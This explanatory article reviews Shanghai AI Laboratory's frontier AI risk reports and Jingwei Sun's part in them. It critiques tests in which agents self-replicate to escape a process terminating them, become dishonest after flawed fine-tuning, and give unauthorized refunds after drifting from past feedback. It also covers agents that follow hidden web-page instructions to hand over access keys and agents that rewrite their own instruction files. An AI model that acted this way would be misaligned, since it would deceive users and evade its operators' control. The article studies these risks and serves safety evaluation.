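# Jingwei Sun and Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier AI risk reports

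## What are the reports, and what is known of Jingwei Sun's part in them?

Jingwei Sun is a co-author of two technical reports in which Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, tested large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) for severe risks. These include cyber attacks, manipulation of people's opinions, deception, and self-replication, in which an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) installs working copies of itself on other machines without human supervision. The first report, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), appeared in July 2025 and is 97 pages long. The second, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 as version 1.5 under the same title, with newer models, new test scenarios and countermeasures. A large group wrote each report, so no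 conclusion in either can be taken as Sun's personal opinion.

### What the reports credit to Sun

The title page of the first report lists the laboratory as sole author, with a request to cite the work as "Shanghai AI Lab (2025)". The report's entry on the preprint server arXiv lists 36 people, so the same document can also be cited as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025). Sun's position, 24th, does not show how much Sun contributed, because the list is alphabetical by surname, except that Bowen Zhou, the laboratory's director, comes last.

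An Authorship section after the conclusions is more useful. It sorts the 36 into a scientific director (Zhou), two overall technical leads, five leads who managed sub-teams, 15 core contributors, including Sun, and 13 contributors. The section defines a core contributor as someone who "made a substantial and consistent impact across the project", whereas a contributor took part in only some of its execution. But it names no task, experiment or chapter for any core contributor, and it lists the names within each role alphabetically by first name.

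In the list of names, an asterisk marks people who had left the team, and a dagger marks staff of Concordia AI, the laboratory's partner organisation. Sun's name has neither, so Sun was still on the team in July 2025, on the laboratory's side of the partnership.

The second report has 21 authors, all under the laboratory's name, and no authorship section. Sun is thirteenth. The order is neither alphabetical nor explained, so it shows little more than that Sun was not one of the three co-leads (Dongrui Liu, Yi Yu and Jie Zhang) or the two corresponding authors (Xia Hu and Jing Shao). The acknowledgments list eight other people and Concordia AI, and credit no work to Jingwei Sun. Lihao Sun, one of the eight, is a different person. Only five of the 15 core contributors to the 2025 report are also listed as authors on the 2026 update: Jingwei Sun, Boxuan Zhang, Jia Xu, Lige Huang and Zicheng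 Liu.

Separate papers show what three of those five worked on. Lige Huang and Zicheng Liu share first authorship with Jie Zhang on two cyber papers. *PACEbench*, by Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), provides simulated networks for AI agents to break into, and *RvB*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), sets an attacking agent against a defending agent that repairs the vulnerabilities. Boxuan Zhang is joint first author of *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, a study of self-replication by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025). Sun is not an author of any of these three papers. Nor is Sun an author of *Your Agent May Misevolve*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), on agents that drift into unsafe behaviour as they accumulate memories and tools, or of the 2025 paper by Hu, Wang and colleagues on dishonesty learned from flawed training data, which the second report cites. Together, the five papers touch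 on four of that report's five risk areas. Sun's absence from them doesn't show that Sun worked on the fifth, persuasion, because somebody can work on an experiment for a report without signing the paper that covers the same subject.

No English-language staff page, talk or interview has surfaced in which Sun describes or comments on this work. Other researchers publish under the same name, so a paper without the laboratory's affiliation is not evidence about this Sun. Jingwei Shi is a separate core contributor to the first report.

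### The laboratory and Concordia AI

Much more is on record about the laboratory than about Sun. The newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI as state-backed laboratories that anchor their cities' AI ecosystems. When AI safety institutes from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in November 2024, China was absent, and experts were speculating whether Beijing would pick one institution to coordinate its safety work or build a national network. In its *Profile* of the laboratory, MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, considered it an important player in either case. MERICS also described the laboratory as a driver of both AI development and AI safety, so it has a stake in the technology.

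Zhou, the laboratory's director and chief scientist, has argued for years that safety lags behind capability. In mid-2026 he made this case in the official magazine of China's internet regulator. According to Trivium China's summary of the article, *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he wanted the country to stop treating AI safety as an afterthought and complained that companies build their models first and add guardrails later. The laboratory runs its own safety research under the SafeWork brand, which also appears in the full name of the framework behind the two reports.

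Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise for AI safety and governance in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), which it wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI. It also co-wrote Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and conducted the biological and chemical tests in the first report. Three of the 36 people named in that report are marked with a dagger for Concordia: Yawen Duan as a lead, Weibing Wang as a core contributor and Qi Guo as a contributor.

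Based on Concordia's biological and chemical tests, the group could not rule out that most models had passed its early-warning threshold. The second report did not update those tests, and its acknowledgments thank Concordia only for the framework and the first report.

### The framework and its vocabulary

The reports are easy to confuse with the similarly titled Frontier AI Risk Management Framework v1.0 (SafeWork-F1-Framework), a separate document that the laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework sets out how to describe a risk, where to put thresholds and what should happen when a model crosses one. The reports apply that method to particular models. The seven risk areas in the first report fall under only three of the framework's four major categories: misuse, loss of control and systemic risk.

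The method starts with what the laboratory calls E-T-C analysis, which describes a risk by its deployment environment (E), threat source (T) and enabling capability (C). Harm comes from a specific combination of the three, so a model's capability alone does not determine how dangerous it is.

For self-replication, the environment could be a cluster of servers that runs a company's services, where an AI agent has permission to start and stop programs. The threat source is the agent itself, once its pursuit of a task departs from what its operators want. The enabling capability is the skill to notice an overload, plan a response and issue the commands that launch more copies of the agent. Even a very skilled model can't copy itself without access to servers, and an agent with both access and skill may still launch only as many copies as the task needs.

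Zhang and colleagues observed this difference when they asked agents to keep an overloaded service running, in ten trials per model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct both replicated in all ten, so a test of only whether a model can replicate would not have distinguished them. But the Qwen model made more copies than necessary in every trial, while Claude never did.

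From descriptions of this kind the laboratory derives two sorts of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that it regards as intolerable. A yellow line sits below the red line as an early warning, and corresponds to a concrete threat scenario that could contribute to the intolerable outcome. The lines divide models into three risk zones:

| Zone | What the laboratory prescribes |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
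| Yellow | Stronger mitigations and controlled deployment |
| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk is down to an adequate level |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have written risk frameworks to govern their own models, whereas Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its zones to other developers' models. Its first report covers 18 models from seven companies, none of them the laboratory's own. The laboratory can recommend that a developer suspend a red-zone model, but it cannot enforce this, and the developers have not committed to act on its ratings.

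The thresholds are also provisional. The laboratory calls them "preliminary references" based on current expert baselines and safety requirements, and it wants more comprehensive threat modelling before anyone sets firm ones. This matters most for a model near a threshold, because a modest change to the threshold could put the model in a different zone.

The first report gives results for collusion, in which several AI agents cooperate to defraud the users of a simulated social network, but the laboratory chose not to assign it a zone. Its stated reason is that systemic risks arise from a mixture of human and social elements, so thresholds based on a model's capabilities cannot represent their full scope. This is a sensible application of E-T-C analysis, and it arguably applies to persuasion too, for which the laboratory did assign zones. How much harm a persuasive model does also depends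 on who is listening, through what channel, and what other information they have.

The AI-45° Law is the principle that the laboratory presents as its guide in this work. Zhou proposed it at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, and Yang, Lu, Wang and Zhou set it out in a paper later that year. The law is drawn as a chart with AI capability on one axis and AI safety on the other. Balanced progress follows the 45-degree diagonal, and a field that gains capability faster than safety moves to the capability side of that line. Despite its name, the law is a norm. In the first report's wording, capability and safety "should ideally be synchronized".

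The principle is somewhat useful as a guide to what deserves attention. It explains why the laboratory treats a decline in safety from one generation of models to the next as a warning even when no model has crossed a red line. It is much weaker as a measurement, because an angle of 45 degrees means something only if both axes have comparable scales, and the reports have no single scale for safety. They compute a separate safety score for each experiment, with its own formula, and a lower score means a riskier model. These scores can show whether newer models do worse on a given test, but not how far AI as a whole lies from the diagonal.

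## What did the second report change, and what did it find?

Shanghai AI Laboratory ran new experiments for its second report, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in five of the seven risk areas from its July 2025 report: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and development (R&D), and self-replication. It did not repeat the first report's tests of collusion or of biological and chemical risks, so the second report has no results for newer models in those areas. The laboratory also summarised several old experiments in the five areas without rerunning them, including one in which models tried to persuade human participants.

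The laboratory lists 13 models available by 31 January 2026. They include OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Zhipu's GLM-4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8. No experiment covers all 13, and the self-replication test covers none.

| Area | New experiment | Models | Countermeasure tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into simulated networks | 10 newer models | Repair by opposing agents |
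| Persuasion | Changing another model's opinion or vote | 10 newer models | Training the listener to resist |
| Deception | Fine-tuning on flawed data | 4 open-weight models | Reducing the flawed data |
| Uncontrolled AI R&D | Reusing memories and tools | 11 newer models | Safety reminders |
| Uncontrolled AI R&D | Rewriting instructions after reading a forum | 4 open-weight models | None |
| Self-replication | Keeping a service running under threat of termination | 21 variants of older models | None |

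The laboratory assigned no risk zones in the second report. The overview table has no column for them, and the chapters and change log don't place any model in green, yellow or red, or mention a yellow or red line. By contrast, Bowen Zhou's web page on the first report presents the three zones as one of that report's main features.

Without zones, readers cannot tell what decision a score should lead to. GPT-5.2 scored 0.280 on the cyber benchmark, but the laboratory does not say whether it would accept routine deployment at that score or want stronger controls. Readers also cannot tell whether the newer models have moved into a worse zone than their predecessors. The laboratory concludes that current risks are "manageable", but it gives no threshold for checking this.

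### Cyber attacks and automated repair

PACEbench, the laboratory's benchmark for AI-run cyber attacks, has 32 challenges. In 17 of them, an agent faces a single machine with a known vulnerability. Seven use networks of several machines, and most of these networks include secure machines as well as vulnerable ones, so the agent has to work out which to attack. In another five, the agent has to break into one machine to reach the next. The last three put a vulnerable machine behind an up-to-date web application firewall, a filter that blocks malicious requests. The laboratory presents this as an expansion by 17 scenarios, but Liu and colleagues had already described the same mix of 32 in October 2025, so the expansion seems to be relative to the first report.

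An agent gets up to five attempts at each challenge and succeeds by retrieving a hidden string. The overall score, out of 1, is a weighted average in which single and defended challenges count for 20% each, and mixed and chained challenges for 30% each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 0.335, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 0.280. Grok 4 came last with 0.012, although the laboratory wrote that ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B came last, with 0.075. Claude solved ten of the 17 single-machine challenges (0.59), but scored only 0.37 on mixed networks and 0.13 on chains. No model completed the hardest chain. Claude and Gemini 3 Pro broke into its first machine but failed to reach the next.

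The most reassuring cyber finding contradicts the results table. The laboratory writes that no model solved any of the defended challenges, but its table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 a score of 0.333 in that category, or one challenge out of three. Their overall scores add up only if that success counts, so the table is more likely to be right. The "no model" wording may be left over from Liu and colleagues' paper, in which none of seven older models got past a firewall. The chapter's conclusion still refers to seven models, although the table has ten. The discrepancy matters because the firewalls had no publicly known weaknesses, and Liu and colleagues had written in advance that a single success would mark "a critical leap in capability".

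The models may also be capable of more than their scores show. The laboratory acknowledges that it may not have drawn out their full ability, which a motivated attacker would try to do. It also acknowledges that in some areas it used benchmarks instead of studying how much the models help human attackers.

Its countermeasure is RvB (Red Team vs. Blue Team), the contest between an attacking and a defending agent. Over five rounds, the defender uses the attacker's write-up of each vulnerability to repair the code. Neither model receives further training. In the version that Huang and colleagues formalised, the agents start each round afresh, but the repairs to the system carry over. A repair counts only if the attack then fails and the service still works.

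By the fifth round of RvB, the defender succeeded in 90% of cases. When the laboratory had the agents cooperate instead, up to 60% of cases ended with a broken service. RvB broke no services and processed over 18% less text. The results are promising, but the 90% success rate depends on the attacker. The laboratory used the same model on both sides and stopped each attack after 30 turns, so a repaired system could still fall to a stronger attacker or one given more turns.

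### Persuasion between models

In the persuasion tests, one model talks to another and tries to change its opinion or its vote. All ten newer models usually succeeded. In the opinion test, success rates ranged from 82.2% for Doubao Seed 1.8 to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the voting test, they ranged from 65.3% for GPT-5.2 to 94.4% for Doubao. It is hard to call any model the most persuasive, because Doubao came last in the opinion test and first in the voting test, while Claude dropped from joint first to seventh.

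The laboratory concludes that current reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, are significantly more persuasive than earlier generations. But it acknowledges that reasoning gave no consistent advantage in the voting test. The comparison is harder to interpret because the laboratory discusses Gemini 3 Pro as a reasoning model here but lists it as a standard model elsewhere.

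*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly and found that adding a model's reasoning to its argument raised persuasion rates by 21 percentage points on average. However, meaningless padding or repeated conclusions could work as well or better, so the models being persuaded were partly responding to length.

People may be persuaded by quite different things than models are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements of persuasion with what had changed people's minds, and found only slight agreement. Models gave more weight than people did to topical overlap and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A 98.8% success rate against another model is therefore weak evidence about human voters, though it is good evidence that models are easy to persuade.

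The laboratory's countermeasure protects the model being persuaded. The laboratory had GPT-4o add reasoning and personality traits to 9,566 records of human behaviour to capture how people resist persuasion. It trained two older Alibaba models on the result, then used reinforcement learning to reward them for keeping their position on topics where they held strong views. Average opinion shift fell by 62.36% for Qwen-2.5-7b and 48.94% for Qwen-2.5-32b. The 62.36% figure seems to come from an arithmetic error. The table gives the smaller model's average shift before training as 3.56, but the table's eight rows average 3.33, which makes the reduction about 60%.

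A more serious concern is that a model trained to resist manipulation may also resist a good argument. The laboratory found no loss on benchmarks such as HumanEval (coding) and GPQA (science questions), but these do not measure whether a model still changes its position when it is wrong. The laboratory also used only older models as persuaders, so it did not test the defence against the ten models it had just found so effective. The training also does nothing to protect people from a persuasive model.

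### Dishonesty from flawed training data

The deception experiment in the second report follows the 2025 paper by Hu, Wang and colleagues on emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. The laboratory fine-tuned (trained further) four open-weight models on answers with errors in mathematics, code or medicine. To measure dishonesty, it established each model's belief under neutral conditions, then checked whether the model contradicted that belief under pressure.

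All four models became more dishonest. Subtle errors often did as much damage as severe ones, which is worrying because they are harder to filter out. Training on conversations that biased users had rated highly also made models more dishonest, though these users were simulated.

The laboratory then mixed flawed medical answers into a clean set of instructions, varying the flawed share from 50% down to 1%. Dishonesty fell as that share fell, so the flawed answers contributed to it. But even at 1%, dishonesty was still about 30 percentage points above the original level for Qwen3-235B and about 24 points above it for Seed-OSS-36B. The laboratory concludes that contamination of 1 to 5% is enough to cause substantial dishonesty.

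That conclusion needs a comparison with the same training with 0% flawed answers, because fine-tuning on clean data could also change how honest a model is. The laboratory included this control group, but its discussion of the results gives no number for it. Without that number, a reader can't tell how much of the 30-point rise at 1% came from the flawed answers.

Cleaning the data is also the countermeasure. The laboratory calls it "effective" in the change log but necessary and insufficient in the chapter, and the evidence better supports the chapter's assessment.

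### Agents that pick up unsafe habits

Shao and colleagues call an agent's drift into unsafe behaviour "misevolution". For example, after past refunds earned good feedback, a customer-service agent might start offering refunds it isn't authorised to give.

The laboratory tested memory by giving agents a list of past actions and the feedback each had earned, followed by a new request. It used 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each response was unsafe. Across the 11 models, the average unsafe rate was 12.5% without the memories and 66% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, with no unsafe responses in either condition. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt lowered the 66% average only to 53%.

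The effect of the reminder varied a lot. GPT-5.2's unsafe rate fell from 100% to zero in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service. The rates for Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS-36B rose from 80% to 100% in sales, but with ten cases per field, that is a difference of only two cases and could easily be chance. The laboratory designed the lists of experiences itself, so its results show how agents respond to bad precedents but not how often agents would accumulate them in ordinary use.

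The second report included two tool tests. In one, an agent made a tool for one task and could then reuse it in a similar but more sensitive task. This led to unsafe outcomes in 24% to 56% of 25 cases, depending on the model. In the other, agents looked for code in public repositories. The repositories contained malicious code, and the agents went ahead with it in 82% to 95% of 371 cases.

With malicious repositories, the reminder cut the rate from 95% to 3% for Gemini 3 Pro, from 86% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 84% to 21% for GPT-5.2, but barely changed it for Kimi K2 or Seed-OSS-36B. The laboratory concludes that reminders offer "only superficial protection". That is fair for the memory test and for most of the tool-reuse results, but too sweeping for malicious code, where a simple reminder removed most of the risk in three leading models.

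### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for personal AI agents that can run programs, edit files and use a web browser for their owners. An agent's core instructions are in a "SOUL" file, which the agent can rewrite. Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a forum where these agents post and comment. The laboratory wanted to find out whether agents would rewrite their instructions after reading the forum, and whether this would make them easier to attack.

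The second report ran agents on four open-weight models for 48 hours, with initial instructions that called for low, medium or high caution. Agents based on MiniMax-M2.1 rewrote their files most actively, while those based on less capable models read posts without changing anything. Starting with high-caution instructions made agents much less likely to rewrite their files.

The laboratory then gave all four models one rewritten file from a MiniMax agent with medium caution. Before and after doing so, it tested the models on 30 web pages containing hidden malicious instructions, such as one to hand over an access key.

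| Model | Successful attacks with the initial file | Successful attacks with the rewritten file |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 (3.33%) | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 (36.67%) | 10 of 30 (33.33%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 (23.33%) | 4 of 30 (13.33%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 (53.33%) | 10 of 30 (33.33%) |

The attack success rate fell by between 3.33 and 20 percentage points, and the laboratory concludes that this kind of self-modification "preserves rather than degrades safety". The evidence supports a much narrower claim, that one rewritten file did no harm on these 30 attacks and may have helped two of the four models. For each of the other two, only one fewer attack succeeded. Three of the models used a file that a different model had written, so the test does not show how they would behave after their own changes.

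The forum's content probably mattered too. An agent that classified the 100 most popular posts put 34 under safety awareness and 12 under attacks. The laboratory reports a total of 38%, so eight posts must have been in both groups. The combined share was about 25% in random samples. The laboratory attributes this emphasis to human interference in the forum. Reading warnings about attacks for two days may well make an agent more suspicious, but a forum that encouraged blind trust could have the opposite effect.

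The laboratory also acknowledges that it did not test closed models and that it tested only changes to SOUL files. OpenClaw agents also stored what they had learned in other places, including notes, logs and program code.

### Self-replication under threat of termination

In the new self-replication test, an agent runs as one copy of a service on a cluster of servers and is instructed to keep the service continuously available. An automated process keeps shutting down copies to free up resources. If the agent adds copies to its existing deployment (a managed group of copies), the process will keep removing them, but the agent can avoid this by creating a separate deployment.

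Most models started new copies, but few made the move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of trials, DeepSeek-V3 in 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%. Many models also made too many copies. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in 90% of trials in this test, but never in the earlier test, in which agents had to keep an overloaded service running.

This is a useful warning that restraint in one setting may not carry over to another, but it doesn't show that the agents were trying to save themselves. In one trial the laboratory describes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a working new deployment, saw that the old one was still shrinking, and created another. It seems to have misjudged whether the job was finished. Spare copies are also a reasonable precaution when something keeps deleting them, yet the laboratory still counted more than three copies as too many, as in the earlier test.

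Zhang and colleagues, who published the same experiment separately, define the overuse count as the total number of copies that an agent creates across its trials. The laboratory's table gives Qwen-2.5-72b a count of zero, even though it replicated in eight of its ten trials, and the laboratory describes one trial in which it repeatedly asked for nine copies. Either the table is wrong or the laboratory counted differently this time, and both possibilities weaken the comparison with the earlier test. The change log also mislabels Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overuse rate, which rose from 0% to 70%, as its "Operation Recovery rate", so a reader could mistake a worse result for an improvement.

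The laboratory also treats moving to a new deployment as both the correct solution and the danger. An agent that stays put fails the task, but according to the change log, the test is meant to detect "unauthorized 'escape'". Zhang and colleagues respond that they neither ignore escape nor endorse it as safe, because they record it as task completion and measure risk separately through excess copies. This doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that moved out of the process's reach with exactly three copies would complete the task and register no overuse.

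Whether the move is dangerous depends on what the operator wants, which the instructions leave unclear. The laboratory warns the agent that the cluster is short of resources and that services might be scaled down, but also tells it to take "appropriate measures" to keep its own service running. The instructions don't forbid a new deployment, so an agent that creates one could be evading control or doing its job. The laboratory could distinguish between these explanations by telling agents that freeing up resources takes priority and counting how many still move.

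## How were the reports received, and do their conclusions still hold?

The known responses all concern the first report. They mostly treat it as evidence about China's attitude to AI safety, and none re-examines an experiment or disputes a score.

### Reactions to the first report

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote about the report in *Import AI 422* six days after it appeared (Clark, 2025). He called it a thorough assessment whose findings "rhyme" with those of Western laboratories, and concluded that China cares about the same safety risks as the West.

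Alex Colville disputed that conclusion two days later in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). His main evidence was a set of standards from China's internet regulator. They require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to guard against a list of 31 risks, topped by violations of "core socialist values". Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and instead described the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some but also included official positions on national unity.

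This is good evidence about what a chatbot must pass before it can legally launch in China. It has little bearing on the first report, which Colville does not mention and whose seven risk areas do not include political speech. Clark's view of the laboratory and Colville's view of the regulator could therefore both be right.

A Chinese source supports this reading. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, observed in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. If CAICT is right, the laboratory's reports are unusual among Chinese evaluations, and Clark generalised too quickly from one laboratory to all of China.

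In October 2025, Karson Elmgren, Scott Singer and Oliver Guest wrote in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the framework and the first report were a "significant step forward" for risk evaluation in China, which had previously engaged little with dangers such as strategic deception. They also considered the Chinese work "far more nascent" than its US and UK counterparts.

They added that the laboratory had used Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. The similarity that Clark noticed is therefore weaker confirmation of the findings, because laboratories that study the same risks with similar methods tend to get similar results and may share the same mistakes.

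Concordia's newsletter is a poor guide to how the reports were received, because Concordia worked on both the framework and the first report. Two issues from late 2025 covered studies behind the second report without raising objections. AI Safety in China #23 summarised Zhang and colleagues' finding that over half of 21 models tended towards uncontrolled self-replication. The next issue reported Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models did not yet pose a significant cyber threat in the real world.

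### Adoption and citation

Bowen Zhou's Tsinghua University page describes the first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" and cited in later research. The page names no institution, so the claim of adoption rests on Zhou's word. An institute could confirm it by showing that it rates models against the laboratory's yellow lines or runs the laboratory's tests. The laboratory's use of Inspect isn't evidence that institutes adopted the report, because Inspect is an institute's tool that the laboratory adopted.

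Support from the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, would not settle the matter either. AI Frontiers describes the association as a coalition of existing organisations. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member, and Zhou is one of the association's leaders.

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the first report among several "rigorous endeavors" to assess frontier models. It then criticises existing evaluations as a group for concentrating on known hazards, lacking fine-grained design and relying too heavily on data from older benchmarks.

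It is reasonable to ask whether the first report has these faults, but Tong and colleagues do not identify any test in it that has them. Their complaint about known hazards also fits the report poorly, since the laboratory tested for self-replication and for collusion between agents. They were also introducing their own benchmark, with 94 risk dimensions, so they had a reason to stress the gaps in earlier work.

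No detailed independent review of either report has surfaced. The second report needs one more, because some of its tables contradict its text.

### Later Chinese frameworks

The laboratory and Concordia published a new version of the framework, Framework 2.0, in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, it has six stages, from identifying risks to governing them, and includes red and yellow lines. The latest known edition of the risk reports, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, predates it, having come out in February 2026, so there are no known ratings of models under Framework 2.0.

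At a forum during the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, experts released five pieces of work on AI safety, including technical tools, grading standards and emergency plans. A new risk report could have been among them, but Wang and Gao (2026) did not name any of the five in *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布*, their report for Chinese state television.

Three other Chinese documents from late 2026 cover similar ground, but only one clearly draws on the framework:

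- **The open-weight framework by Concordia and Z.AI.** Tse and colleagues wrote it as a companion to Framework 2.0 and adopted its red and yellow lines. This is real use of the framework, though by one of its co-authors. They cite the first report for a narrower point, that low deployment costs make it easier to repurpose open-weight models for harm.
- **The national AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0.** In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the national standards committee presents it as a successor to its own versions 1.0 and 2.0. Zhou chairs the committee's working group on AI safety, as AI Safety in China reported. That gives him a possible route to influence, but it is not evidence that the text draws on the laboratory's work.
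- **DeepSeek's risk policy.** It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it uses the term "red lines", according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. These categories overlap heavily with the laboratory's, but such categories are common in the field, and Yicai Global reports no link between the two. This is a resemblance only.

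In their open-weight framework, Tse and colleagues also identify a problem with the laboratory's original zones. The laboratory prescribes controlled deployment for a yellow-zone model, but a developer cannot control deployment once anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Tse and colleagues therefore call for the developer to restrict or stage the release before the weights are published, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers while it decides whether to publish them. This advice cannot be applied to open-weight models that are already public.

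### Newer models

In July 2025, the first report concluded that no model it tested had crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks. That conclusion was about the models of the time and is no longer a reason for reassurance.

Tse and colleagues sensibly recommend that developers retest the affected parts of a model, rather than rely on earlier results, after any material change in its training data, later training, architecture, tool use or how it is released. A new generation of models usually changes several of these at once, so by that rule the 2025 verdict does not apply to the models of late 2026.

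There is also evidence that cyber capabilities have grown. At the July 2026 conference, Concordia presented results from monitoring 47 frontier models. According to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), Concordia warned that frontier models could now find software vulnerabilities on their own and might launch attacks. Five months after the second report called current risks "manageable", Xia Hu, a corresponding author of that report, said at the same conference that attack incidents involving AI had already occurred.

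In August, Concordia published an update in AI Safety in China headlined "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". The indices suggest the opposite of the reassuring 2025 verdict, in which Concordia had a stake, although they are not a rerun of the laboratory's tests.

At least one developer has also become more cautious. The second report tested GLM-4.7, from the company now called Z.AI. With GLM-5.3, in August 2026, the company let vetted security partners evaluate the model first, citing the risk that its abilities could help attackers as well as defenders. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, so it is partly the company's description of its own conduct.

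Among the reports' other conclusions, a finding that models lack a dangerous ability can become outdated with the next release. The first report's warning about biological and chemical risks is likely to hold for longer, because newer models are unlikely to have less knowledge of biology and chemistry. Better safeguards could still make that knowledge harder to misuse.

Results on model behaviour could change in either direction. Tong and colleagues found that attacks on basic content safeguards succeeded much less often against Gemini 3 Flash Preview than against Gemini 2.5 Flash. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version optimised for long reasoning, was less safe than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2 on several measures. Concordia similarly reported in AI Safety in China in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

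The second report's results on deception and unsafe habits are therefore best read as applying only to the models it names. Its self-replication results are the most dated because they come from older models.

### Why one body's thresholds cannot stand in for another's

Organisations that assess AI risk measure different things and start from different baselines, so Concordia's August headline does not mean that models have now crossed the laboratory's yellow line.

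Two Chinese assessments from late 2025 reached very different conclusions. AI Safety in China reported that CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Weeks earlier, Liu and colleagues had concluded that current models were not yet a significant cyber threat.

These results are compatible, since a model could easily do badly on CAICT's test and still pose little danger by Liu and colleagues' measure. CAICT measured, among other things, how often non-experts could get working attack code out of a model, which they did in 32.7% of attempts, and its ratings also counted ordinary faults such as hallucinations. Liu and colleagues measured whether an agent could break into computer systems by itself.

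DeepSeek's policy has a different kind of threshold, which depends on what other companies' models can do:

| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Main conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, but below the frontier | Further analysis of red lines, mitigations and approval by an ethics committee |
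| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, a sufficient safety margin below the red lines and written records |

If DeepSeek had an unreleased model in L2 and a competitor published the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's model could drop to L1 without becoming any less capable. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line would not change, because it is tied to a threat scenario. DeepSeek's approach has some logic, since releasing a model adds less risk when a stronger one is already public. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

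Many thresholds are also too vague to compare. Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies, and every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Two companies could both promise to prevent "severe" harm and still disagree about whether a particular model was safe to release.

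Safeguards also complicate the comparison. Tse and colleagues would judge a closed model as its developer deploys it, with monitoring and training to refuse harmful requests, but an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through further training. Two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of a threshold because an attacker can remove the safeguards from the open-weight one.

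The laboratory used a different cyber benchmark in its second report, so that report doesn't show whether newer models cross the laboratory's yellow line for cyber attacks. To find out, someone would have to run the July 2025 tests on those models and apply the same threshold.
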